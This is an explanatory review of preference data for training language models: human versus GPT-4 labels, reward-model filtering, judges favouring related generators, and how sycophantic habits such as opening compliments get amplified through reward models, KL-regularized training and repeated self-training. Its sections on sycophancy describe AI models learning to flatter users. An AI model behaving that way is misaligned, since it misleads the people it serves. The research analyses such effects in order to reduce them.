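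They trained on three subsets of UltraFeedback with 10,000 prompts each, and the models averaged between 57.3 and 58.1. The original HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs and human ratings, reached 58.0. At around 10,000 pairs, human-labelled data therefore did about as well as data labelled by GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because each subset used only some of UltraFeedback's generators, but it suggests that size explains much of the gap between the two full datasets.

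### Checking the labels with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues also used the scores from the reward model, FsfairX, to check the labels. FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They call the model independent, but its developers trained it on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP. Its agreement with UltraFeedback's labels was similar to its agreement with the others, although training on UltraFeedback might be expected to inflate it.

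A label can be correct even when the reward model disagrees with it. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so agreement of 70–80% is roughly what a second human labeller might reach. Some of the disagreements probably involve near-identical responses, and in others the reward model may be wrong. The figures are not evidence that the human labels in HelpSteer2 are less reliable than GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback.

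The team then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five. They kept pairs with a clear, reasonably difficult prompt and a chosen response that the reward model scored above the rejected one. Of these, they dropped pairs whose chosen response scored low compared with others in its dataset. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. This version did poorly at coding and instruction following, so they added back about 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code. The final UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

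This result depended on the reward model's filter. Without it, the same recipe scored 52.86 on Llama and 58.79 on Qwen, worse than TuluDPO on both. Removing pairs on which the label and the reward model disagree is a sensible way to reduce noise, but like NVIDIA's filter for agreement between labellers, it can't remove a shared bias. UltraMix also provides little evidence about combining human and model labels, since 81% of it comes from TuluDPO and under 2% from HelpSteer2.

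### Contexts, size, generators and benchmarks

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the labels. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by where its prompts came from and trained a model on each part. The models' average scores ranged from 56.7 to 58.9, although GPT-4 had labelled every part. Differences in the size of the parts account for some of the spread, but the models trained on five of the six parts each scored best, or tied for best, in at least one category. Training on a dataset with many mathematics questions tends to improve a model's performance in mathematics, regardless of who labels the data.

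Dataset size also matters. Training on the full UltraFeedback gave a score about three points higher than training on the 10,000-prompt subsets. Mathematics makes up a smaller share of TuluDPO than of ORPO, but TuluDPO contains many more mathematics pairs in total, and training on it gave better results on most of the mathematics tests.

Generator strength had a surprisingly small effect. Each of the three 10,000-prompt subsets used responses from a different group of UltraFeedback's generators. Training on responses from the strongest group, which included GPT-4, led to an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. Ivison and colleagues conclude that label quality matters more than generator quality.

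The benchmarks also suit some datasets better than others. Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a test of programming, from 57.93 to 70.68, the best result of the five datasets. But it cut the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05, and the model's overall average barely moved. Mathematics and code make up under 9% of HelpSteer2's prompts but account for four of the 14 benchmarks. Advice, planning and role play make up about 18% of its prompts, and none of the benchmarks tests them directly, so a developer building an assistant for home bakers would learn little from either dataset's average.

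### Which response does the teaching

Ivison and colleagues' finding about generator strength is in tension with later work. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) combine mathematical analysis with experiments and conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Improving the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones, while making the rejected responses worse had relatively little effect.

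This conclusion conflicts with the usual advice to make the gap between the two responses as wide as possible. Pan and colleagues argue that a wide gap helps mainly because datasets with wide gaps tend to have better chosen responses. Once the two responses differ enough for the model to learn from the pair, making the rejected one still worse adds little. Delta learning, the idea behind the Olmo 3 recipe, instead emphasizes the gap itself.

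UltraFeedback's strongest generators did not produce the best model, though they should have if Pan and colleagues are right. This may be because strong models write responses of similar quality, which makes the labels less reliable. The averages for the three groups also differ by only 0.8 points, so chance may explain the order.

Pan and colleagues also study an online form of DPO, which trains on newly generated responses, and show that it effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so the policy learns to imitate them. If ordinary DPO behaves similarly, the policy can learn habits directly from the chosen responses, and the model that wrote those responses matters much more than the one that wrote the rejected ones. A developer who takes every chosen response from one model would then be copying that model's habits, such as complimenting users, along with the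 content of its answers.

### When the reward model comes from another family

Which data look best can change when a method other than DPO is used. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, most of them with human labels or votes. The mixture raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank responses correctly, from 61.0 to 79.8. It also raised the average for best-of-N sampling with 16 responses from 56.9 to 58.3. But with PPO, the policy trained using the mixture's reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 for the policy trained using the UltraFeedback reward model.

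*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to that test, reports that PPO results also depend on a reward model's lineage, meaning the model from which its developers built it. In four of its PPO runs, the policy and the reward model both came from the Tülu 8B family, and the prompts resembled the reward model's training data. The policies averaged between 59.5 and 60.4, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7. Reward models from other families, or with mismatched prompts, produced weaker policies in PPO even when they did well on the benchmark and at best-of-N sampling.

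One plausible explanation is that PPO pushes the policy to produce new kinds of text, which a reward model from the same family may judge more reliably. The experiment can't confirm this, because the weaker group in *RewardBench 2* combines unrelated reward models with mismatched prompts. Even so, researchers who compare human and synthetic datasets through PPO should build all their reward models from the same starting model.

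### People and models labelling the same responses

To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would have people and a model label the same pairs of responses, then train on each set of labels with everything else unchanged. Work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human labeller with a language model, drew attention to this comparison. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says that early RLAIF research, including a 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, claimed that AI feedback could fully replace human preference data, especially for chat. Developers argued over whether AI feedback worked, and it eventually became the default.

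Later, more cautious studies used broader tests that included reasoning, and got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to models. Lambert says no study has worked out the right balance across all domains, partly because academics rarely have access to high-quality human data. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He suggests this advantage may come less from the labels than from other factors, such as the prompts, which also confound the public comparisons.

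Ivison and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct test with AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback with models and offers both human and model labels. Training on 9,686 human-labelled pairs gave an average score of 56.2, and training on 19,465 pairs labelled by GPT-4 gave 56.9. The GPT-4 set is twice as large, so the 0.7-point difference can't be attributed to the labeller. The test is also weak because neither set moved the model far from its starting score of 56.8.

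Lambert's rule of thumb, from the early debates over RLAIF, is that human data are high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic preference data are low-noise and high-bias. Human data are harder to collect and filter but give a reliable signal once cleaned. Synthetic data are easier to start with but can have built-in "tricky second-order effects".

Experiments that compare average benchmark scores can test only the part of this rule about noise. If many labels contain random errors, the model should learn less from each pair and score lower. The evidence for even this part is weak, because the reward model agreed with HelpSteer2's human labels about as often as with GPT-4's. Bias is harder to detect. A policy that opens every reply with a compliment can still solve equations and write working code, so its average may not change. To find this bias, researchers have to count the compliments or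 compare the labels with an independent standard.

The rule also makes human labels sound more neutral than they are. The Chatbot Arena votes moved the model consistently towards less safe responses, which random noise would not do. The votes accurately reflect what the site's visitors like, but they are biased data for a developer who wants a safe assistant.

### A judge related to the generator

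A more serious objection to UltraFeedback's win in the 2024 comparison is that GPT-4 supplied its labels, OpenAI's models wrote many of its best-rated responses, and Ivison and colleagues then used GPT models to grade some of the results. GPT-4 judged responses in AlpacaEval, part of the instruction-following category, and two GPT-based classifiers marked the answers for truthfulness.

Suppose GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers with a friendly opening and a tidy list. A policy trained on those ratings learns to produce these features, and if GPT-4 or a closely related model then grades the policy, it will reward them again. The dataset will appear to have improved the policy even if users see no benefit. This possibility affects much of the result, because truthfulness and instruction following account for about 85% of the total gain from the better version of UltraFeedback.

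Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect. They call a model trained on a generator's data its student, and they define preference leakage as the inflation of a student's scores because the judge is related to the generator. The judge and generator can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
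- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The researchers generated answers to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then asked the generators to judge the students against one another. The preference leakage score for generators $i$ and $j$ is

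$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

Here $W_{ii}$ is the win rate of generator $i$'s student when $i$ is the judge, and $\bar W_i$ is the same student's average win rate under both judges. The terms $W_{jj}$ and $\bar W_j$ are the same quantities for generator $j$'s student. A score of zero means that, on average, the judges don't favour their own students.

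In one test, GPT-4o and Gemini each favored their own student. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged, an average of 45.95%. Its win rate under GPT-4o was therefore about 19.9% higher than its average, in relative terms. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so its win rate under Gemini was 16.9% higher than its average. The leakage score is the mean of these two relative differences, 18.4%.

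Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores were large for some pairs of models and close to zero for others.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | –0.1% | 1.7% |

Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. Li and colleagues also had three people compare responses to 100 questions. Relative to these human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama favoured its own least. The researchers suggest that a generator with a more distinctive style gives its students more to copy.

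Leakage weakened as the generator and judge became less closely related. With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the generator and judge were the same model and between 19.3% and 22.3% for inheritance. It was 8.9% for closely related models in the same family and 2.8% for more distant ones. Mixing in human-written answers, or answers from many other models, reduced leakage roughly in proportion to their share of the data. There was no clear threshold below which the generator's share was safe.

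When asked which responses came from their own students, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance, so the responses did carry traces of the generator. Having another model rewrite the responses to remove their style reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had nearly the same effect.

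### How far the objection reaches

The large figures come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates the generator's answers. When Li and colleagues used DPO, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. They credit the training method, but the DPO test also changed the role of GPT-4o and Gemini, which chose between pairs of responses instead of writing the answers. The 5.2% therefore measures how much a labeller's preferences pass through its labels. It doesn't show that leakage under DPO would be equally low when the related model also writes the chosen responses, as OpenAI's models often did in UltraFeedback.

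Favouritism can't explain all of UltraFeedback's success. Training on StackExchange, where people wrote and voted on the answers, raised the truthfulness score to 67.4, close to UltraFeedback's 69.3. Djuhera and colleagues' comparison used benchmarks scored without a judge, through answer keys, simple checks or tests that run the code. UltraFeedback still beat HelpSteer2 on these by about 1.0 point on Llama and 1.4 on Qwen, though the datasets also differ in size. The 2024 ranking is probably right about UltraFeedback as a dataset for those benchmarks, but the size of its lead in truthfulness and instruction following is less certain.

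The effect looks modest on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to conclude much about leaderboards in general.

Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the related model's response minus the rate at which it wrongly picks the other model's. With no remedy, error bias was 17.8 points. This is also some of the most direct support for the half of Lambert's rule that says synthetic labels are biased, since people and GPT-4 judged the same responses.

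| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge not to favour related responses | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| Correcting all scores by one estimated amount | 20.7 |
| Correcting each score using similar held-out cases | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made a large difference. Paraphrasing failed here, even though rewriting the responses had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment. Whether rewriting helps may depend on the judge or on what it removes.

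A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing judges that had no part in writing the data. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that assess the step-by-step work of AI agents, uses separate models as generators and judges. It takes the median score of three judges, keeps a pair only if a separate direct comparison gives the same winner, and has two people check a sample. Using different models prevents any model from judging its own output, but different models may still belong to the same family or have learned from the same teacher model, and few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

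## Theory of how a generator's habit becomes a learned reward

A generator's habit can affect a reward model's scores in at least four ways. Using people instead of a model to judge the responses changes only one of them.

### Four routes into the scores

The simplest way for a generator's habit to reach the reward model is through a gap in the preference data. If every candidate answer is four paragraphs long, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on the score the reward model gives a two-line answer. That score is then a side effect of training on long answers.

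A habit can also accompany quality. Labellers pick a response for its advice, and the compliment at the start of it wins too.

The judge's own taste can enter the labels directly, as when GPT-4 favours answers written in its own style.

The reward model also has biases before its training begins, because developers usually build it from an existing language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. Training on preference pairs corrects these biases only where the pairs contain relevant examples. If compliments never appear in the data, the starting weights largely determine how the reward model scores a compliment.

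When people do the labelling, their tastes replace the model judge's, but the coverage gap, the link between habit and quality, and the starting weights all remain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* states its theorems about human labellers, but the mathematics uses only the probability that one response beats another, so it also applies to a model judge. The paper also conjectures that labels favour agreement with the user most strongly when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. For example, someone who believes that old flour makes dense bread may ask about it and then choose the response that agrees. The paper doesn't test this, but giving the two jobs to different people would be a simple precaution.

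### How a compliment earns a higher score

A generator's habit can be linked to the quality of its responses. Suppose half of a generator's responses about bread give good advice. Three-quarters of the good responses and one-quarter of the bad ones open with a compliment, so half of all responses open with one. Labellers always choose the response with better advice, and choose at random when the advice is equally good.

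In mixed pairs, one response has a compliment and the other doesn't. Of every 16 such pairs, the complimentary response gives better advice in nine, equally good advice in six, and worse advice in one. It wins the nine where its advice is better and half of the six ties, for a total of 12 out of 16, or three in four.

Suppose the reward model can detect only the compliment. It then has one number to learn, the gap $g$ between the scores of complimentary and plain responses. Its average loss on mixed pairs is

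$$L(g) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

This is lowest when the predicted win rate matches the actual one, so $\sigma(g)=3/4$ and $g=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. The other pairs don't affect $g$ because the model gives both responses in each pair the same score.

### From the score to the policy

In KL-regularized training, the policy maximizes its average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model, which is the model it started as. A smaller $\beta$ lets it move further. The best possible policy has a known form:

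$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^{g/\beta}$, which is $3^{1/\beta}$ here. At $\beta=1$ the odds triple, and at $\beta=0.5$ they rise ninefold.

| Compliments before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 98% |

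*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for the change in how often any feature appears:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the feature's rate before training, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with and without it, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. The paper infers that a policy hardly changes when it almost always or almost never shows the feature, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. The bottom row of the table fits this at $\beta=1$. But at $\beta=0.1$ the reward gap outweighs the small starting rate, so a rare feature stays rare only if training is fairly gentle.

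The same calculation applies to a labeller's taste. With the three-percentage-point shift considered in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a policy that starts out giving compliments 50% of the time ends at 53% with $\beta=1$ and 77% with $\beta=0.1$.

These figures assume that training finds the best possible policy, but in practice PPO only approximates it and is often stopped early. A value of $\beta$ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so the percentages show how the effect grows and are not forecasts for a particular model.

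Best-of-N sampling needs no such idealization. If the reward model detects only compliments, it selects a complimentary response whenever the N candidates include one. The chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 20% of responses contain compliments, choosing the highest-scoring of just four candidates raises the rate to 59%. The size of the score gap makes no difference, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. In practice the formula gives an upper bound, since a reward model also scores other features and may rank a response without a compliment first. In an experiment by Hahm and colleagues, a planted habit rose from 20% to 60% with 16 candidates, compared with an upper bound of 97%.

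### When the reward model can also detect quality

Suppose the reward model can judge the advice perfectly. Suppose also that the response with a compliment wins exactly half of the mixed pairs with equally good advice, and that the advice explains the result of every other pair. Rewarding compliments would then not help the model predict which response wins.

Compliments still become more common, because training favours good advice and three-quarters of the good responses contain a compliment. But their rate now rises from 50% towards 75% instead of 100%. Training can therefore spread a habit even when the reward model doesn't reward the habit itself, but only up to the habit's rate among the generator's best responses.

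Real reward models sometimes misjudge quality. Suppose this one correctly identifies advice as good or bad in 80% of responses. Among mixed pairs whose advice it rates as equal, the complimentary response still wins 68% of the time, because the model is more likely to have underrated it. The compliment therefore still helps predict which response wins, and training will reward it.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this problem for DPO. It separates the features that determine people's preferences from "spurious" features that only correlate with them. A policy can come to rely on a spurious feature if responses with it win more often on average, or if differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality. Both conditions depend on the data source, so adding more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove the reliance.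 The analysis assumes a policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, which is much simpler than a large language model.

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. Each response in a tie is equally likely to be recorded as the winner. In the bread example, adding one tie for every mixed pair would cut the compliment's win rate from 75% to 62.5%. For the reward model that detects only compliments, the gap would shrink from 1.10 to 0.51. They also show that a tie has no effect if the policy already favours both responses equally. But the developer must know which habit to vary and be able to change it without changing the response's quality.

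Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a method can, in theory, recover the features behind people's real preferences without measuring the spurious ones. Their proof assumes that separate hidden variables generate the text, one set for the preferred features and another for the spurious ones, and a developer can't easily check whether real responses meet that condition.

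Scoring each response separately can even reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose nine of ten complimentary responses each beat a plain response 60% of the time, while the tenth, which tells the baker to eat raw dough, wins only 1% of the time. Compliments win 54% of these pairs, so a model that detects only compliments would reward them. A model that scores every response accurately would give the complimentary ones a slightly lower average than the plain one, because the tenth scores so badly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that the difference in average scores determines the direction of change when training is very gentle. As training gets stronger, the highest-scoring responses matter more. At $\beta=1$, compliments would rise from 50% to 57% of responses despite their lower average score.

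### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can keep a policy from reflecting what people want, even when the reward model is perfect. Without the penalty, a policy that maximizes reward always gives the most popular response, even if only 51% of people prefer it. The penalty prevents this by holding the policy close to the reference model, but as a result the policy also keeps that model's habits.

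For two responses, the trained policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labellers' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the labellers are bakers, 60% of whom prefer a short answer to a long one, and the reference model gives the short one 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the odds are $1/9 \times 1.5 = 1/6$, so the trained policy gives the short answer about 14% of the time. It would match the bakers' 60% if the reference model were evenly split, and it would never give the short answer if the reference model never did.

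Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a policy almost completely ignores some people's preferences. They worry mainly about minorities, but in the bread example the majority loses out. Replacing the KL penalty with other measures of divergence from the reference model doesn't solve the problem.

They propose replacing the penalty with the term $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The objective can then be rewritten as

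$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r(x,y)}$ over all responses. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this policy gives each response in proportion to people's preferences. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other regularizer has this property.

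The basic version failed in practice because the entropy term rewards a language model for giving some probability to every string it can produce, including an enormous number of meaningless ones. One small model's perplexity, a measure that rises as text becomes less natural, went from about 7 under standard RLHF to over 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the term only to responses that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% on Llama 2 7B and 41% on the smaller OPT-1.3B. It also more than doubled the average length of Llama's responses, which may be a new distortion. Because the reference model determines which responses qualify, the method can't recover a kind of answer that the reference model hardly ever gives.

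The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution of responses and that training finds the best one, which real training doesn't achieve. The evidence that the extreme case is common is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues found that reference models often gave one response in a pair nearly all of the probability, but they suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since each additional word makes an exact text less probable. A model may still give long answers often, because a long answer can have millions of possible wordings, each very unlikely. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that matching people's preferences is a sensible goal only for matters of taste. For example, an assistant shouldn't wrongly blame the flour 40% of the time just because 40% of labellers do.

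### Repeated training on a model's own output

Developers often train a model on text from an earlier model, then use the new model to write the next dataset. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) shows that repeating this can cause model collapse, in which models first stop producing rare kinds of text and later produce output that varies little and barely resembles the original data.

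One cause of the loss of variety is the limited size of each sample. If one response in 1,000 recommends a sourdough starter, a dataset of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no such advice. A model that learns only from that dataset won't recommend a starter, and neither will a model that learns only from the first model's responses. If this cycle continues for long enough, every response will be the same.

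Model collapse doesn't favour any particular habit. A habit's chance of taking over equals its original share of responses, so a compliment found in 20% of responses has a 20% chance of spreading to all of them and an 80% chance of vanishing. Model collapse alone therefore can't explain why habits that labellers reward keep becoming more common.

The proof assumes that each model learns only from the previous model's output. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model in this way, its perplexity on the original task rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

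Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They compare the two approaches in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times the error after the first. With accumulation, it is

$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

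times the first error, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation. The data added in round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise matters less and less. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also finds that accumulation prevents collapse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues confirmed the pattern with language models of up to 125 million parameters. Their original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so keeping the original text protected the models even though no person had written it. With image models, accumulating data greatly slowed the loss of quality, but some variety still disappeared, including details such as glasses.

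Preference pipelines are closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. TuluDPO, for example, still includes the older UltraFeedback data. But keeping the old data also keeps the habits of the models that generated it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover people's choices between responses, which they list as future work.

### Repeated training on selected output

When a model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs, selecting among those outputs steers it toward what the selector prefers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that produces $K$ candidates, from which a person picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the person's reward for it. The next model trains on the picks, and the cycle repeats.

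When the number of candidates $K$ is very large, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^r$, up to a constant. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as KL-regularized training with $\beta=1/t$. If a compliment adds $\ln 3$ to $r$ for the person choosing, the share of responses with a compliment rises from 50% to 75% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. With only two candidates, the share rises more slowly, to 62.5% after one round and 74% after two.

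Ferbach and colleagues prove that this process continues until only the responses with the highest reward remain. Selection can't add responses that the first model never produces. Responses tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. In the bread example, the share of responses with compliments will therefore settle at 75% if the people choosing care only about good advice. If they like compliments even slightly, every response will eventually have one.

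The proof assumes that the reward stays the same in every round and that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected responses. Rejection sampling with a fixed reward model comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Most preference training does not, because developers hire new labellers, update the reward model and also train on rejected responses.

Mixing in original data limits the drift without stopping it. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee applies when selected responses make up less than $1/K$ of each training set, where $K$ is the number of candidates people choose from. That is less than half for two candidates and less than a quarter for four. Above that share, the theorem no longer sets a limit, though drift isn't inevitable. In the bread example with two candidates, compliments would level off at about 62% if half of every training set were original data.

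A selection rule that looks neutral can create a bias. In an experiment with small pictures, Ferbach and colleagues selected pictures by how confidently a classifier could recognize them, without favouring any category. The mix of categories still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even. Real data may offer less protection against deliberate manipulation, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in picture experiments that a limited amount of real data did not counteract malicious selection.

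These studies all follow a single model, but developers also train on output from other companies' models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that learn from each other's output. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if both training sets contain enough real data. But adding more human-selected data to one model's training set can make that model match its own users' preferences less well. The added data change the first model's output, which changes the second model, and the second model's output then enters the first model's training set. If the two groups of users want different things, this feedback can outweigh the direct benefit of selection. The proof assumes that the loss functions have convenient mathematical properties, which those of large neural networks lack. In the paper's experiments, though, more human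 selection also failed to improve alignment consistently.

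## Surveys of what people want against what models offer

A generator can distort preference data by never writing some of the answers people want. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know both what people would choose and what models write in reply to the same requests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly from Meta, collected both for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They surveyed 15,000 adults in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same 60 everyday prompts to 21 language models.

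### Two dimensions of values

The researchers compared answers on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and having a say in decisions.

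Answers to everyday prompts can differ on both dimensions. For the prompt "Help me talk to my mom," a traditional answer might advise the user to listen respectfully and remember what children owe their parents, while a secular-rational one might advise setting limits. For another prompt, about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, a survival-oriented answer might suggest something cheap and sturdy, while a self-expression answer might suggest a gadget for making her own music.

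Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses in the survey. For each prompt, the researchers picked three responses that differed clearly in values, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth option was the model's ordinary reply. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, translated where necessary, and chose a favourite response to each. About 70% of the prompts tested one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which had mattered most to people in a smaller exploratory study. The rest tested individualism or views on gender roles.

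### What people chose and what models wrote

A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In every country the scores centred near 0.5 and spread widely in all directions. The five countries looked similar, although the same dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests are less political than that survey's questions about God, abortion and national pride.

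The models wrote 20 answers of their own to each prompt. A judge based on GPT-4o then decided whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response people had seen. The judge's decisions matched the researchers' hand labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. French, Italian and Portuguese gave similar results with more scatter. In Hindi, however, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper about Wikipedia stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

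Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did on at least one dimension. These percentages are shares of people's average scores, so they don't mean that people disliked 59% of the models' answers.

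The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the judge almost always had to pick a side. A response only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored 1, while a person with equally mild secular views might have chosen the balanced response and scored 0.5.

People's scores are also noisy, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary reply. People chose that reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each is based on only about three choices. If people ignored values and chose by wording, their scores would also average about 0.5 and vary widely.

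The researchers left these choices out because the ordinary reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it gave those values two of the four options. When they did include it, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in each country still fell on the survival side. Even so, people chose the ordinary reply more often than the 25% expected from random choice, so it evidently suited many of them, especially Americans. The survey is good evidence that people often choose kinds of answer that models rarely write, but weaker evidence that the models fail 59% of people.

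### When the option is missing

Labellers for preference datasets usually choose from at most four responses, so Zhang and colleagues checked which kinds of answer appeared in sets of four. They sampled each response separately at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets a model choose fairly freely among words other than the most likely one. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

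Hiring more labellers can't fix this. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, and all four candidate responses offer secular comfort. Religious labellers who would have liked a mention of faith can only pick the kindest of the four. The dataset then records a preference for kindness, and adding more labellers would only measure that preference more precisely.

Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either. It makes the choice of words more random, but the values in a response can stay the same. At a temperature of 1, all four of GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Adding more models has a similar weakness, because nearly all of them lean the same way.

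### Asking for different answers together

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They give the model a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one output, so it can make each one different from those before it. With this instruction, GPT-4o answered the procrastination prompt by offering a friendly chat in one reply, suggesting talking through the task in another, and proposing five minutes of work in a third.

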